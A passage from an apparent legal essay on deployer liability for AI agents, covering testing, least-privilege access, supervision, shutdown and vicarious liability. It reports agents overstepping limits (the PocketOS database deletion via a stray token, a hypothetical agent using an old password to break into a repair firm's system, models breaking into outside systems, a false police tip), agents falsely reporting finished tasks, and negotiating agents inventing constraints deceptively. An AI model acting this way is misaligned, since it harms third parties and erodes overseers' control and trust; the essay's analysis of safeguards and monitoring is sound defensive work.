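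A bad test result changes the company's legal position. Suppose the agent wrongly turns off the heating in three of 60 winter trials, and a manager puts it in charge of the boilers anyway because the launch date is fixed. The tenant can then use the test report to show that the company knew about this fault in this agent, instead of having to argue about what it should have known. That knowledge could support a claim based on the law of entrustment as well as an ordinary negligence claim.

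Where a company's legal responsibility depends on what it should have known, ignorance is a poor defense. A company that skips testing because its managers think that safer also loses the chance to find the fault before someone gets hurt. If the company responds to the three failures by leaving shutdowns to its staff, or by correcting the agent and testing it again on fresh tasks, the same report becomes evidence that it took care.

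Repeating the test until the agent passes does not fix the agent, because it can pass by chance. An agent with a 1% failure rate has a 37% chance of completing 100 trials without an error. If the company runs that test five times without changing the agent, it has a 90% chance of at least one clean result. The company should therefore keep records of every run, including the failures, and a lawyer for an injured tenant should ask to see all of those records.

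## Limiting what the agent can reach and do

Even 6,000 clean trials leave some risk that an agent will make a serious mistake, so a deployer should also limit how much damage a mistake can do. The usual rule in computer security is the principle of least privilege, which gives a person or program only the access a task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies call strict adherence to this rule "critical" for AI agents. Following it takes some discipline, because broad access is easier to set up and every limit makes the agent a little less useful.

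### Systems, rights and logins

The company first has to choose which systems the agent can reach. The property company's agent needs the tenants' messages, a list of approved contractors and some of the building controls, but not the payroll or the managers' mailboxes. Keeping a system out of reach is most inconvenient when a job involves more than one department. If a tenant disputes a rent charge and the agent cannot see the accounts, the tenant has to wait for an employee.

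An agent may have read-only or write access to each system. Write access includes adding, changing and deleting, which many systems can allow separately. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an agent that also destroyed a year of lecture notes. Renumbering pages requires permission to change files, but not to delete them. An agent that cannot delete anything will leave duplicates for somebody else to clear up. Read-only access is safer but still carries some risk, because the agent can pass on what it reads.

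The agent also needs a way to log in. If it uses the maintenance manager's account, it can do everything the manager can, and the records will list the agent's actions under the manager's name. The company cannot shut the agent out without shutting out the manager. A separate account solves these problems, but it may need another paid license, and some older systems offer only one kind of account.

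Even an agent with its own account can let people do things they aren't permitted to do themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs software updates and can write to any file on a company's devices. An insider without special rights asks it to apply a security patch and tidy up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The property company could limit the agent's access based on who is making the request, so that a message from apartment 12 opens only apartment 12's records. But the agent would then need help from staff to warn the neighbors downstairs about a leak.

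### A limit on spending

The property company's agent pays contractors from an account that holds $400,000. With unrestricted access, it could pay out the whole balance before anyone checked. If the bank limits the agent to $500 per payment and $5,000 per day, and an employee reviews the payments every morning, the agent can lose at most $5,000 between reviews.

The $500 limit would not be enough alone, since 800 payments of $500 would empty the account. The daily allowance also has to run from review to review. If it resets at midnight and the review is at nine in the morning, the agent could spend $5,000 in the evening and another $5,000 before the review. If nobody reviews payments on weekends, the company could lose $15,000 between Friday's review and Monday's. If the reviewer does not notice the bad payments, the company can lose $5,000 every day.

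Suppose that 15 bills a month exceed $500 and that an employee needs ten minutes to pay each one. That takes two and a half hours a month, which costs $100 at the $40 hourly wage used earlier. The limits reduce the largest possible loss by $395,000, so under Hand's formula they are worth $100 a month even if the agent would empty the account only about once in 330 years. No feasible test could show that an agent is safer than that. Delay can add to the cost. If a plumber will not start without an $800 deposit, a burst pipe may run until morning. The company could set a higher limit for emergency payments to contractors it already knows.

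A company can also make purchases easier to reverse. IMDA's working group suggested that if staff review an agent's purchases once a week, the company could negotiate a right to cancel them within a week. Suppliers may charge more for that.

Spending limits do not prevent other kinds of harm. In the group's hypothetical about the assistant that broke into a cloud provider, the user's card had a payment limit, but that did not stop the break-in. The heating needs its own limits. The controls could reject any setting below 64°F in an occupied building, which would have prevented the shutdown that made the tenant ill. They could also let the agent change only one building an hour, so that a misread schedule could not leave all 40 buildings cold on the same night. Staff would then have to step in when a sudden frost required changes everywhere.

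### Expiry dates, test copies and backups

Permissions often outlast the reason for granting them. The company could give the agent a door code that works only from nine to eleven on the day of a plumber's appointment, though somebody would have to issue a new code if the plumber came late. The software should also check the agent's permissions each time the agent acts. If it checks them only at startup, the agent or an attacker who has taken control of it can keep using access that the company has since withdrawn.

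The company should keep test systems separate from live ones. In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted data from a live database during development work. According to Fortune (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically. However, somebody has to keep the test copy up to date, and some faults will still appear only in the live system.

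Backups should be kept in a separate account whose credentials the agent never sees, because otherwise it could delete them along with the originals. This requires extra storage, and after a mistake the staff may have to wait for someone with access to restore the data. Restoring records cannot undo harm to a tenant's health or recover a payment.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It lost its live database on April 24, 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The company was using Cursor, an AI coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane.

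The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, where PocketOS tries out changes before they go live. It found a credential that did not match and tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Deleting the volume required a token, a string of characters that works like a password for software, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services, but it also allowed volumes to be deleted. The agent sent one command, and nine seconds later the live database and the backups in the same volume were gone.

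The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. On Sunday Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the recovery took Railway 30 minutes once its chief executive, Jake Cooper, had spoken to Crane. Railway had kept "disaster backups" at another site, as its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

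Several access decisions made the loss possible, and people at two companies had made them.

| Access decision | Who made it | A narrower choice |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a working token in a file the agent could read | PocketOS | Keeping tokens where the agent cannot read them |
| Creating a token that covered the whole account | PocketOS, through a process that Railway designed | A token for one project or environment |
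| Deleting a volume immediately on a single command | Railway | The 48-hour delay that Railway's website already had |
| Keeping backups in the volume they were meant to protect | Railway, which designed them, and PocketOS, which relied on them | A recent copy in a separate account |

The two companies disagree about the token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted and that nothing warned PocketOS how much this one could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that Railway's process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access. Both could be partly right, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists cover less of an account but do not seem to separate permission to change a web address from permission to delete a volume. A token limited to PocketOS's live environment might still have allowed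 the deletion.

PocketOS has a fair excuse for misunderstanding the token, but less for lacking a recent backup somewhere else, because Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions by software and also delays the deletion of backups.

### Instructions and enforced limits

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain. The agent quoted a rule from its instructions against destructive or irreversible git commands that the user had not requested. (Git is a program that tracks versions of code.) The agent treated the deletion as a breach of this rule, though read literally the rule did not cover it, because deleting a volume at Railway is not a git command. Crane concluded that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing".

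A written instruction in the text the model receives makes some actions less likely. An enforced limit is code outside the model that blocks an action whatever the model produces. In Kouremetis's cybersecurity tests, strict warnings made cheating much rarer but did not eliminate it, so a landlord could not safely rely on a warning alone to protect the door locks.

A court may give little weight to an instruction as evidence of care if the deployer could easily have enforced a limit. An instruction such as "Never turn off the heating in an occupied building" shows that the managers had foreseen the danger, and a claimant's lawyer would ask why they did not remove the agent's ability to do it. Because deployers usually control at least some of their agent's permissions, leaving that ability in place could also fall below the standard of care the IMDA group described.

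The managers also have reason to know that an instruction might fail. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn in joint guidance that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), announced that guidance on May 1, a week after PocketOS lost its database. A court would judge PocketOS by what a reasonable company knew in April, so a deployer that made the same choices today would have a weaker defense.

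Instructions are still worth giving, and sometimes they are all that anyone can reasonably expect. Code cannot easily check whether a reply to a tenant is polite or promises too much. The IMDA group listed telling the agent to ask before any high-impact action as one of the reasonable measures for an ordinary consumer. A company that runs 40 buildings can hire someone to set permissions, so a court would probably expect more of it.

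Enforced limits can also fail, as the approval step did in the software company's case described at the start. A limit works only if the agent has no other way to do the same thing. If an agent cannot delete a file but can erase its contents, the file is not much safer.

### An experiment with broad access

*Agents of Chaos* describes an experiment in which researchers placed very few limits on six agents. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and each had an isolated virtual computer, an email account, a chat channel and persistent memory. They could run any command on their computers and rewrite their own operating instructions. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks working with the agents and trying to make them fail.

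The study describes eleven cases of failure. The agents often obeyed people who had no authority over them, as long as the request did not look harmful. Some disclosed private information, took destructive actions or used computing resources without limit. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not. The agents also refused some improper requests. One repeatedly declined to alter stored records, although it was technically able to.

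These results do not show how often such failures occur, because the researchers looked for examples and did not measure rates. The study also had no comparison group of agents with narrow access, so it does not show how much difference limits would have made. But most of the failures took only ordinary conversation, not technical skill. An agent that answers 3,000 tenants will encounter people who are insistent, confused or dishonest, and it cannot reveal a record it cannot access. *Agents of Chaos* lists an owner who set no access controls as one of several parties who might be at fault, but does not choose between them.

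### The password in the old email

Many of the limits described above would have made no difference when the property company's agent used the stray password in the repair firm's booking system. The agent spent no money, so a spending cap would not have stopped it. Giving the agent its own login would not have helped, since it used a password meant for someone else. Backups of the property company's records would not have restored the repair firm's bookings.

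Limiting what the agent could read might have worked. If it could open only the past year's messages, it would not have seen an older password, though it would also have missed a tenant's earlier complaints about the same boiler. The company could also have searched the mailbox for passwords and removed them before connecting the agent. That takes little time and leaves the agent just as useful, but a search can miss a password.

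Limiting where the agent can go is more dependable. With no web browser, and only a link that creates and cancels the company's own bookings for ordering repairs, the agent would have had nowhere to use the password. Somebody would have to build such a link for each repair firm, though, or staff would have to book by phone. A list of approved websites would take less work, but it would not have helped if the repair firm's site was on the list. Limiting where PocketOS's agent could go in the same way would have made the stray token useless, because the agent could not have sent Railway the command.

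Even if the company never entrusted the password to the agent, the repair firm could argue that it was careless to let the agent both search all the company's old mail and log in to other firms' websites. The repair firm may also have to explain why one password was enough to cancel every customer's jobs, which would matter if a court divided the loss.

### When broad access is reasonable

An agent's permissions are the best record of what a company handed over to it, which is usually less clear than when an owner lends a car. The company can note beside each permission which task requires it, who approved it and when it ends. If the company notes no reason for the agent's access to the $400,000 account, a court may infer that nobody thought about it, which is evidence of carelessness. The claimant must still connect the excess access to the harm, which a tenant suing over a cold apartment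 could not do by pointing to the bank account.

Companies may even volunteer this evidence. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a Financial Times report about outages at Amazon's cloud division. According to the report, engineers had let AI coding tools make changes with operator-level permissions and without mandatory review by a colleague. Amazon disputed much of this and admitted only one small outage, in December 2025, which it blamed on "misconfigured access controls" rather than AI. That answer may protect the reputation of Amazon's AI tools, but in a negligence case it would help the claimant, who has to identify a mistake by a person. Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems.

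A deployer can reply that an agent with very little access is hardly worth having. *Agents of Chaos* concedes that restricting autonomy removes some of these systems' value. If the agent needs permission to read a lease, call a plumber and open a door, it can't help the tenant with the burst pipe while the office is closed.

This reply should succeed if the company can name the work that needs the access, show that narrower access would not be enough, and identify another safeguard that limits the damage. For example, the property company could defend letting the agent open a door at night for a plumber on its approved list if the door code expires after two hours and the tenant gets an alert. The agent could still let in the wrong person, but without this access the apartment may flood.

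The reply fails if the access was merely convenient. Changing a web address did not require a token that could delete PocketOS's database. A company can check for the same problem by comparing what its agent is allowed to do with what it has done. If the agent has not used a permission in three months and does not need it for emergencies, the company would lose very little by removing it.

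## Supervising the agent and taking it out of service

An agent can still make mistakes within its permissions, so the deployer has to watch its work and be ready to take it out of service. Courts have dealt with both tasks before, mainly in cases about employees and building sites.

### Negligent supervision and retention

An employer is liable for negligent supervision if a worker harms someone because the employer failed to take reasonable care in overseeing the worker. Gabison and Xian apply this rule to AI agents and note that the level of supervision depends on the context. They add that an agent may choose other agents to do parts of a job, and that a bad choice is more likely to count as a failure of supervision than of selection. For example, if the property company's agent passed its bookkeeping to a second agent, a court could expect the company to notice.

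Negligent retention is keeping a worker on when the employer knows, or should know, that the worker has proved unfit. In *Yunker v. Honeywell* (1993), Honeywell had rehired a man as a custodian after he served a prison sentence for killing a coworker. He later had angry confrontations with colleagues, and one of them, Kathleen Nesser, found a death threat scratched on her locker. He shot her dead outside her home. The Minnesota Court of Appeals rejected the negligent hiring claim, partly because the job involved little contact with other people, and the negligent supervision claim, because the killing did not take place on Honeywell's premises or involve its property. It let the retention claim go ahead because of what Honeywell had learned, or should have learned, since rehiring him.

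A deployer can therefore choose an agent carefully, test it well, and still be liable for keeping it in service. The deployer also has less excuse for delay than an employer, because an employer has to be fair to the worker and may have to follow a dismissal procedure, and neither requirement applies to switching off software.

An independent contractor normally supervises its own work, but a client may keep control of part of it. Under section 414 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a client that fails to use this control with reasonable care is liable for the physical harm that results, if it owed the victim a duty of care. The official comment says the client must have kept some control over how the work is done. A general right to stop the job, inspect it or make suggestions is not enough. A typical defendant is a main contractor that oversees a building site and could have stopped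 a subcontractor from working dangerously, and that knew or should have known about the danger.

A property company that runs its own agent has a duty regardless of section 414, because it writes the instructions, sets the permissions and can cut off access at any time. The section matters more if the company hires a building-management firm that uses its own agent. If the company insists on approving each heating shutdown, it has kept control of that part of the work and has to exercise that control carefully. Merely receiving the firm's monthly reports would not count as keeping control.

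### Ways to supervise an agent

An approval step suits actions that are rare, serious and hard to undo, such as a large payment. It takes staff time, delays the work and requires someone to be available. In the IMDA group's examples of the software fix and the midnight class, the person whose consent the agent needed was off work or asleep.

Automatic checks compare an action or its result with a rule and alert a person if the rule is broken. They suit harm that develops quickly and that a machine can measure. A thermometer in each apartment could page an on-call manager when an occupied home falls below 62°F, whatever the agent has recorded about the boiler. The check should not depend on the agent's own account, since several agents in *Agents of Chaos* reported finishing tasks they had not finished. False alarms are the main drawback. If tenants who open their windows set off 30 alerts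 a night, the manager will soon ignore them.

Sampling means having a person read a random selection of finished work. It takes little staff time and suits frequent, minor faults. Suppose the staff read a tenth of the agent's consequential actions, or about 47 a week. If the agent gets 5% of its actions wrong, a week's sample has a 91% chance of including at least one error. If it gets 0.5% wrong, the chance falls to 21%. A single disastrous action has a 90% chance of being left out of the sample.

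A later review covers everything the agent did over a period, usually by comparing totals and looking for patterns. It suits losses the company can still reverse, such as the price of a purchase it has a right to cancel. It can also reveal faults nobody would see in a single action, such as paying a contractor twice every month.

According to IMDA, its working group of lawyers acknowledged that meaningful human involvement gets harder to sustain as agents work faster and on more complex jobs. One answer the group discussed was graduated oversight, which matches the amount of human involvement to the risk of each action. The property company could apply it like this:

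| What the agent wants to do | Supervision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about trash collection | A random sample each week | Mistakes are cheap and easy to correct |
| Pay a known contractor's small bill | Spending limits and a morning review | The possible loss is small |
| Adjust the heating | Temperature alerts to someone on call | Harm takes hours to develop, and a person can reverse the change |
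| Make a large payment that the company cannot recall | A manager's approval | A later review would come too late |
| Use a website or tool for the first time | A manager's approval | Nobody has assessed the risk yet |

The last row is included because graduated oversight requires someone to sort actions by risk in advance. No manager would have thought to list "log in to a repair firm's booking system with a password from an old email". If the agent had needed approval before using any new website, a manager could have refused. Such a rule would cause many interruptions in the first few weeks and far fewer after that.

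### How well people catch errors

Suppose two of the 200 irreversible actions each month are seriously wrong. A manager who reads every request and rejects only those two still approves 99% of them, so a high approval rate is poor evidence of carelessness. Approving all 200 without reading them would also be right 99% of the time, so a low number of complaints doesn't reliably show that the manager is careful. The useful figure is the share of bad requests that the manager rejects.

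Experiments on similar tasks suggest that this share may be disappointing. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening baggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, the same proportion as bad requests in the example. People tend to stop looking sooner when they seldom find anything.

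People also defer to a machine's suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast scans using ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the ratings were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists assessed about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to about 45%.

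Neither experiment involved approving an agent's requests, and comparing a payment with an invoice is easier than reading a mammogram, so the property company shouldn't use these percentages in its own calculations. But it also shouldn't assume that an experienced manager will catch nearly every mistake.

A company can measure its own catch rate by planting errors among the requests, as airports do when they project images of weapons onto X-ray screens. The software must block any planted payment that the manager approves. If the manager catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. Several months of planted errors would narrow that range and might also keep the manager alert.

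The request should also say what the action will do. A manager is more likely to give a quick yes to "Approve energy adjustment, building 12?" than to "Turn off the heat in 31 occupied apartments tonight, forecast low 20°F?" The manager should see the original invoice or message too, because the agent's summary may leave out the fact that makes the action wrong.

*AI liability*, the law firm A&O Shearman's account of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement, reports that under English law a professional who exercises no oversight over an AI system's outputs is likely to be negligent. A court that took this seriously would also ask whether the person in charge had the time, information and authority to refuse. A manager who has to deal with 100 requests in ten minutes doesn't have time to review them properly, even if the company formally requires approval.

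### Can monitoring keep up?

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) argues that monitoring may not effectively control AI agents. Complete monitoring is rarely possible even with human agents, because it costs too much or requires expertise that the person in charge lacks. AI agents are harder to monitor because they may work faster and on a larger scale than people can follow, and may take actions that nobody would have predicted. Relying heavily on human monitors also defeats the purpose of using an agent, which is to save human effort.

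Kolt sees promise in having other AI agents do the monitoring, but warns that the monitors can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch and that people may come to trust the arrangement too much. Kolt also points out that monitoring identifies problems but does not prevent them.

The best reply is that the deployer decides how fast its agent may work. The property company's agent takes about 67 consequential actions a day, which an employee could review in an afternoon. A company with a much faster agent can still make it wait before the few actions that could do serious damage. A company that lets its agent work faster than anyone can watch has chosen that speed, so it can hardly use it as an excuse for not supervising the agent.

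Kolt's point about prevention applies to reviews after the event, but a monitor can also check an action before it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that checks for attempts by a model to escape its test environment. When the software detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

Software can also read far more than people can. After finding that Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' work. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan had flagged, about 2% of the total. The search found the four known break-ins again and no others as serious.

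This shows that large-scale review is feasible, but it can come late. One of the four break-ins happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it at least six months later. The monitor was also a Claude model, so it may have shared some blind spots with the Claude models it reviewed. Kolt's argument therefore applies most strongly to companies that run vast numbers of agents and rely on searching the records afterwards, and much less to a landlord with one agent and a short list of dangerous actions.

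### The cost of finding out late

The harm a fault does depends partly on how long it lasts. The table assumes 2,000 consequential actions in a 30-day month and a fault that affects 5% of them.

| Time before anyone notices | Actions taken in that time | Actions affected by the fault |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 3 | 0 or 1 |
| One day | 67 | 3 |
| One week | 467 | 23 |
| 72 days | 4,800 | 240 |

With a weekly review, the agent can take 467 actions before anyone sees an error made just after the last review. On average, an error goes unseen for half a week, during which the agent takes about 233 more actions. Daily review would be one of the easiest improvements for the company to make, because staff would read the same actions in smaller batches. But it would not help with an irreversible mistake, such as the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

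Anthropic took 72 days to notice a false report one of its models had sent to the police. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page.

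The model was taking part in an automated test. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), its job was to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. ABC News reports that its instructions banned buying anything, opening accounts and giving out personal data, among other things, but did not ban submitting forms.

Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). It shut down the testing process, added a validation step for future tests, and turned off Claude's internet access in all internal testing until it had confirmed that its monitoring would reliably catch such behavior. Anthropic told the police on October 7, nine days after the discovery, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

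Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That seems fair, because the website marked the tip as spam and no investigator received it. A negligence claim would probably fail for lack of damage. But the police's spam filter, rather than Anthropic's supervision, prevented the harm. If the tip had got through, detectives might have wasted days on it or questioned an innocent person.

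Asking a person to approve every form on thousands of random websites would have been impractical. Blocking all form submissions automatically would have been easy but would have made the test less realistic. Anthropic could also have run a daily search for forms sent to government sites. The further nine-day delay is harder to justify. A company needs some time to work out what happened, but a two-line email would have been enough to tell the police to disregard the tip.

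### After the first incident

Before anything goes wrong, a deployer can argue that it had no particular reason to distrust its agent. After a serious incident it can no longer argue this, and continuing to use the agent unchanged starts to look like negligent retention. This can be so even if managers never heard about the incident, because courts usually treat what employees learn in the course of their work as known to the company. A complaint that only the night staff received may therefore count as the company's knowledge.

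Not every error is a reason to withdraw the agent. The property company expected about two serious errors a month, so one misdirected payment is little evidence that the agent is doing worse than expected. An incident is stronger evidence if it was expected to be very rare. Suppose tests suggested that the agent would wrongly shut off the heating in an occupied building once in ten years, and it does so in its first month. If the estimate was right, the chance of that was under 1%, so the estimate was probably wrong.

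An organization that knows about one fault in its agent does not necessarily know about the others. The company could not tell from the cold apartment block alone that its agent might use a stray password, but the incident would be a good reason to examine the agent's other work.

Suppose a manager learns that the agent has turned off the heating in one block and cancelled other customers' jobs at the repair firm. The manager should stop the agent in all 40 buildings, because the fault may affect others, and have staff turn the heating back on by hand. Kolt notes that shutting down an agent can be costly or impractical where a lot depends on it. The company should therefore keep staff who know how to run the boilers, and should practice operating without the agent.

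Stopping the agent does not necessarily end its access. Door codes it has issued may still work, payments it has scheduled may still go out, and it may still be logged in to other systems. Somebody has to cancel each of these separately. The company also has to tell the repair firm, which otherwise won't know to change its password.

Before anyone changes the settings, the company should copy the agent's messages, action logs, instructions and permissions, and note which model was running. Some systems delete old logs automatically, and a technician can accidentally destroy the rest by reinstalling the software. The copies will help the company find the cause of the problem, and they may later be evidence in court.

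The company should warn the people affected at once. Tenants in the cold building may need somewhere warm to go, and the repair firm's customers are waiting for plumbers who are not coming. The first message can describe what has happened and promise details later. If managers delay it for fear of seeming to admit fault, the losses will grow, and the company may have to pay for the added losses too. The company should also tell the system provider, which may have other customers with the same problem.

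Finally, the company has to correct the fault and test the agent again before putting it back to work. If the company can remove the agent's ability to turn off the heating, that is a stronger correction than adding "do not turn off the heating" to its instructions. The company can then return the agent's powers one at a time, starting with the messages. If nobody can find the cause of the fault, the company should leave the heating to its staff permanently.

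According to A&O Shearman, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce notes that a user who fails to intervene when errors first emerge may be partly at fault, which would also reduce the damages it can recover from a supplier.

### Does closer supervision bring more liability?

Some managers may conclude that supervising an agent less is legally safer. Section 414 applies only to clients that keep some control, and some members of IMDA's working group argued that a company with more control over an agent has a closer legal relationship with the people the agent might harm.

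According to A&O Shearman, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks an application developer is more likely to have assumed a duty of care if it has actively issued software updates to address risks of harm. The taskforce relies on *Tulip Trading Ltd v Bitcoin Association* (2023). In that case, the English Court of Appeal held it at least arguable that developers of cryptocurrency software owed duties to owners whose currency had allegedly been stolen, because the developers controlled the software by actively fixing its errors.

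A&O Shearman doubts that this will discourage updates. The developer may have a duty anyway, and failing to fix a known danger could breach it. Leaving the danger in place also makes a loss, and therefore a lawsuit, more likely.

The reply is even stronger for a deployer. A software developer may have no relationship with the person harmed, but the property company is the tenant's landlord and runs the agent that turned off the heat. It owes the tenant reasonable care whether or not anyone monitors the agent, so failing to monitor it would increase the risk without removing the duty.

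Leaving the agent unsupervised also would not simply move the liability to somebody else. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the taskforce thinks the more an AI system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm it causes while operating autonomously. The tenant may then be able to sue the developer too, but that does not excuse the landlord for leaving the system unsupervised.

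The managers' worry is more reasonable when a client has hired an independent contractor. In *Hooker v. Department of Transportation* (2002), a crane operator on a California highway project pulled in the crane's stabilizing supports to let other vehicles pass. He later swung the boom without extending them again, and the crane tipped over and killed him. The state transportation department had kept authority over site safety, and there was evidence that its staff knew about the practice. The Supreme Court of California held that the department was not liable merely for failing to use this authority, because it had not actively contributed to the accident.

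That decision protects clients against claims by a contractor's own employees, who can usually get workers' compensation, so it would not necessarily protect the property company against a tenant. If the company hires a management firm and insists on approving shutdowns by the firm's agent, it takes on a risk it could have left with the firm. It can reasonably leave these decisions to a firm it has chosen carefully, or make them properly itself. It would be worst off if its manager could refuse a shutdown but approved every request without reading it.

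## When careful deployers are still responsible

Suppose the property company chose its agent carefully, tested it thoroughly, restricted its permissions and supervised its work, and the agent still turned off the heating one night in January. A negligence claim would probably fail. To recover damages in tort, the sick tenant would need a rule that makes a company liable even when it was not careless itself. The common law has several such rules, but judges developed them for employees, contractors, reservoirs and cars.

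### Employees and frolics

An employer is vicariously liable for a wrong that an employee commits within the scope of employment. *The Phantom Agent*, by Gervais and Nay, quotes the American test from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, under which an employee acts within that scope when "performing work assigned by the employer" or doing something else subject to the employer's control. The employer is not liable for an employee's independent course of conduct that serves none of the employer's purposes.

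Lawyers call a major departure from an employee's work a "frolic", a word an English judge used in an 1834 case about a servant driving his master's cart. A delivery driver who goes two streets out of the way to buy lunch has only made a detour, so the employer pays if the driver hits someone. If the driver takes the van to another city for the weekend, that is a frolic, and the employer does not pay.

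An act can fall within the scope of an employee's job even if the employer has forbidden it. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus company had told its drivers not to obstruct rival buses. One driver pulled across a rival's path and caused an accident, and the company was liable because he was competing for passengers on its behalf.

If these rules applied to AI agents, the property company would probably have to pay for both incidents. Controlling the heating was part of the agent's work. Breaking into the repair firm's booking system wasn't part of that work, but if the agent did it to get the company's repairs done sooner, it was doing the company's business by forbidden means, much like the bus driver.

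### Can software commit a wrong?

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks vicarious liability cannot apply to an AI system. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains the taskforce's reasoning. Vicarious liability makes one person answer for another's legal liability. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot be liable for anything, so there is no liability for its user to take on. The taskforce's statement does not bind any court, but judges are likely to take it seriously. According to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026), the taskforce's chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls, one of the most senior judges in England.

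A company is still vicariously liable for its human staff. If a night manager approved the shutdown without reading the request, the tenant could rely on the manager's carelessness without showing that anyone senior had made a mistake. An English claimant's lawyer should therefore look for an employee who was involved, though there may not be one if the agent acted with nobody watching.

This produces an awkward result. A company would have to pay the tenant if its clerk carelessly turned off the heating, however well it had trained the clerk, but if software made the same mistake, the tenant would get nothing without proving a separate failure by the company.

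Gervais and Nay argue that courts can avoid this result without treating software as a person. They separate whether something has legal rights and duties from whose conduct its actions should count as. Courts already attribute knowledge and intentions to corporations, which have no minds, and American statutes recognize contracts that software makes without human review. On this view, a company that gives an agent discretion takes the risk of how the agent uses it. A broad standing instruction such as "keep the buildings running cheaply" would widen the company's responsibility, as a broad job description does for an employee.

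Two experiments support part of Gervais and Nay's argument. In the first, AI agents faced a series of obstacles in 50 trials. They almost never just repeated a failed command, and none drifted from its goal. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated a software license 100 times. They invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. Gervais and Nay conclude that deception is a predictable by-product of letting agents negotiate. That makes it harder for a deployer to claim surprise, but it does not show that a court may treat the agent's deception as the deployer's own wrong.

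In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission similarly recommended that an organization using autonomous technology in place of human helpers should be liable for it as it would be for those helpers. Because software cannot be careless in the ordinary sense, the group proposed that courts compare its performance with that of a human helper or, once machines outperform people, with that of comparable technology on the market. The EU has not made this recommendation law.

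### Does an agent have frolics?

Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, doubt that the employment rules fit AI agents. To decide whether an employee acted within the scope of the job, courts consider human failings such as drunkenness, fatigue and personal motives. The paper cites a 1968 case in which the US government had to pay for damage caused when a drunken sailor, returning to his ship, opened valves on a drydock. These tests reveal little about whether a break-in was part of an AI agent's job, because software doesn't get drunk or have personal motives.

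They also object that agency law assumes one principal and one agent, whereas a model's trainer, its host, the system provider and the user all influence what an AI agent does. This objection is weaker in the property company's case, because the company gave the agent its work and could have stopped it. Courts also already have to decide who is responsible when one firm lends a worker to another. Cheong and colleagues themselves accept the idea behind employers' liability, that whoever can best manage a risk should pay for it.

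*Acting with AI*, by Yiheng Yao, does recognize a kind of frolic by software. It describes an agent as drifting when it replaces its assigned goal with one that nobody approved. Its example is a companion chatbot that gradually begins to encourage self-harm, although the user never asked for this. In such a case the user's vicarious liability ends, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

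To identify drift, a court would read the log of the agent's actions and ask whether a chain of steps connects the harmful act to a goal that a person set. If the log shows that the agent cancelled strangers' jobs to get a plumber for one of the company's tenants, that connection exists, and the break-in would be an unauthorized way of pursuing an authorized goal. For such cases, *Acting with AI* compares the agent to an independent contractor and would hold liable whoever gave it such unrestricted powers, whether the developer or the deployer. So the property company could not avoid liability by calling the break-in a frolic.

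The comparison is also incomplete because an employee on a real frolic is pursuing his own ends and remains personally liable. The victim can still sue him. An agent has no assets, so releasing the deployer would leave the victim dependent on a claim against the developer, which might fail.

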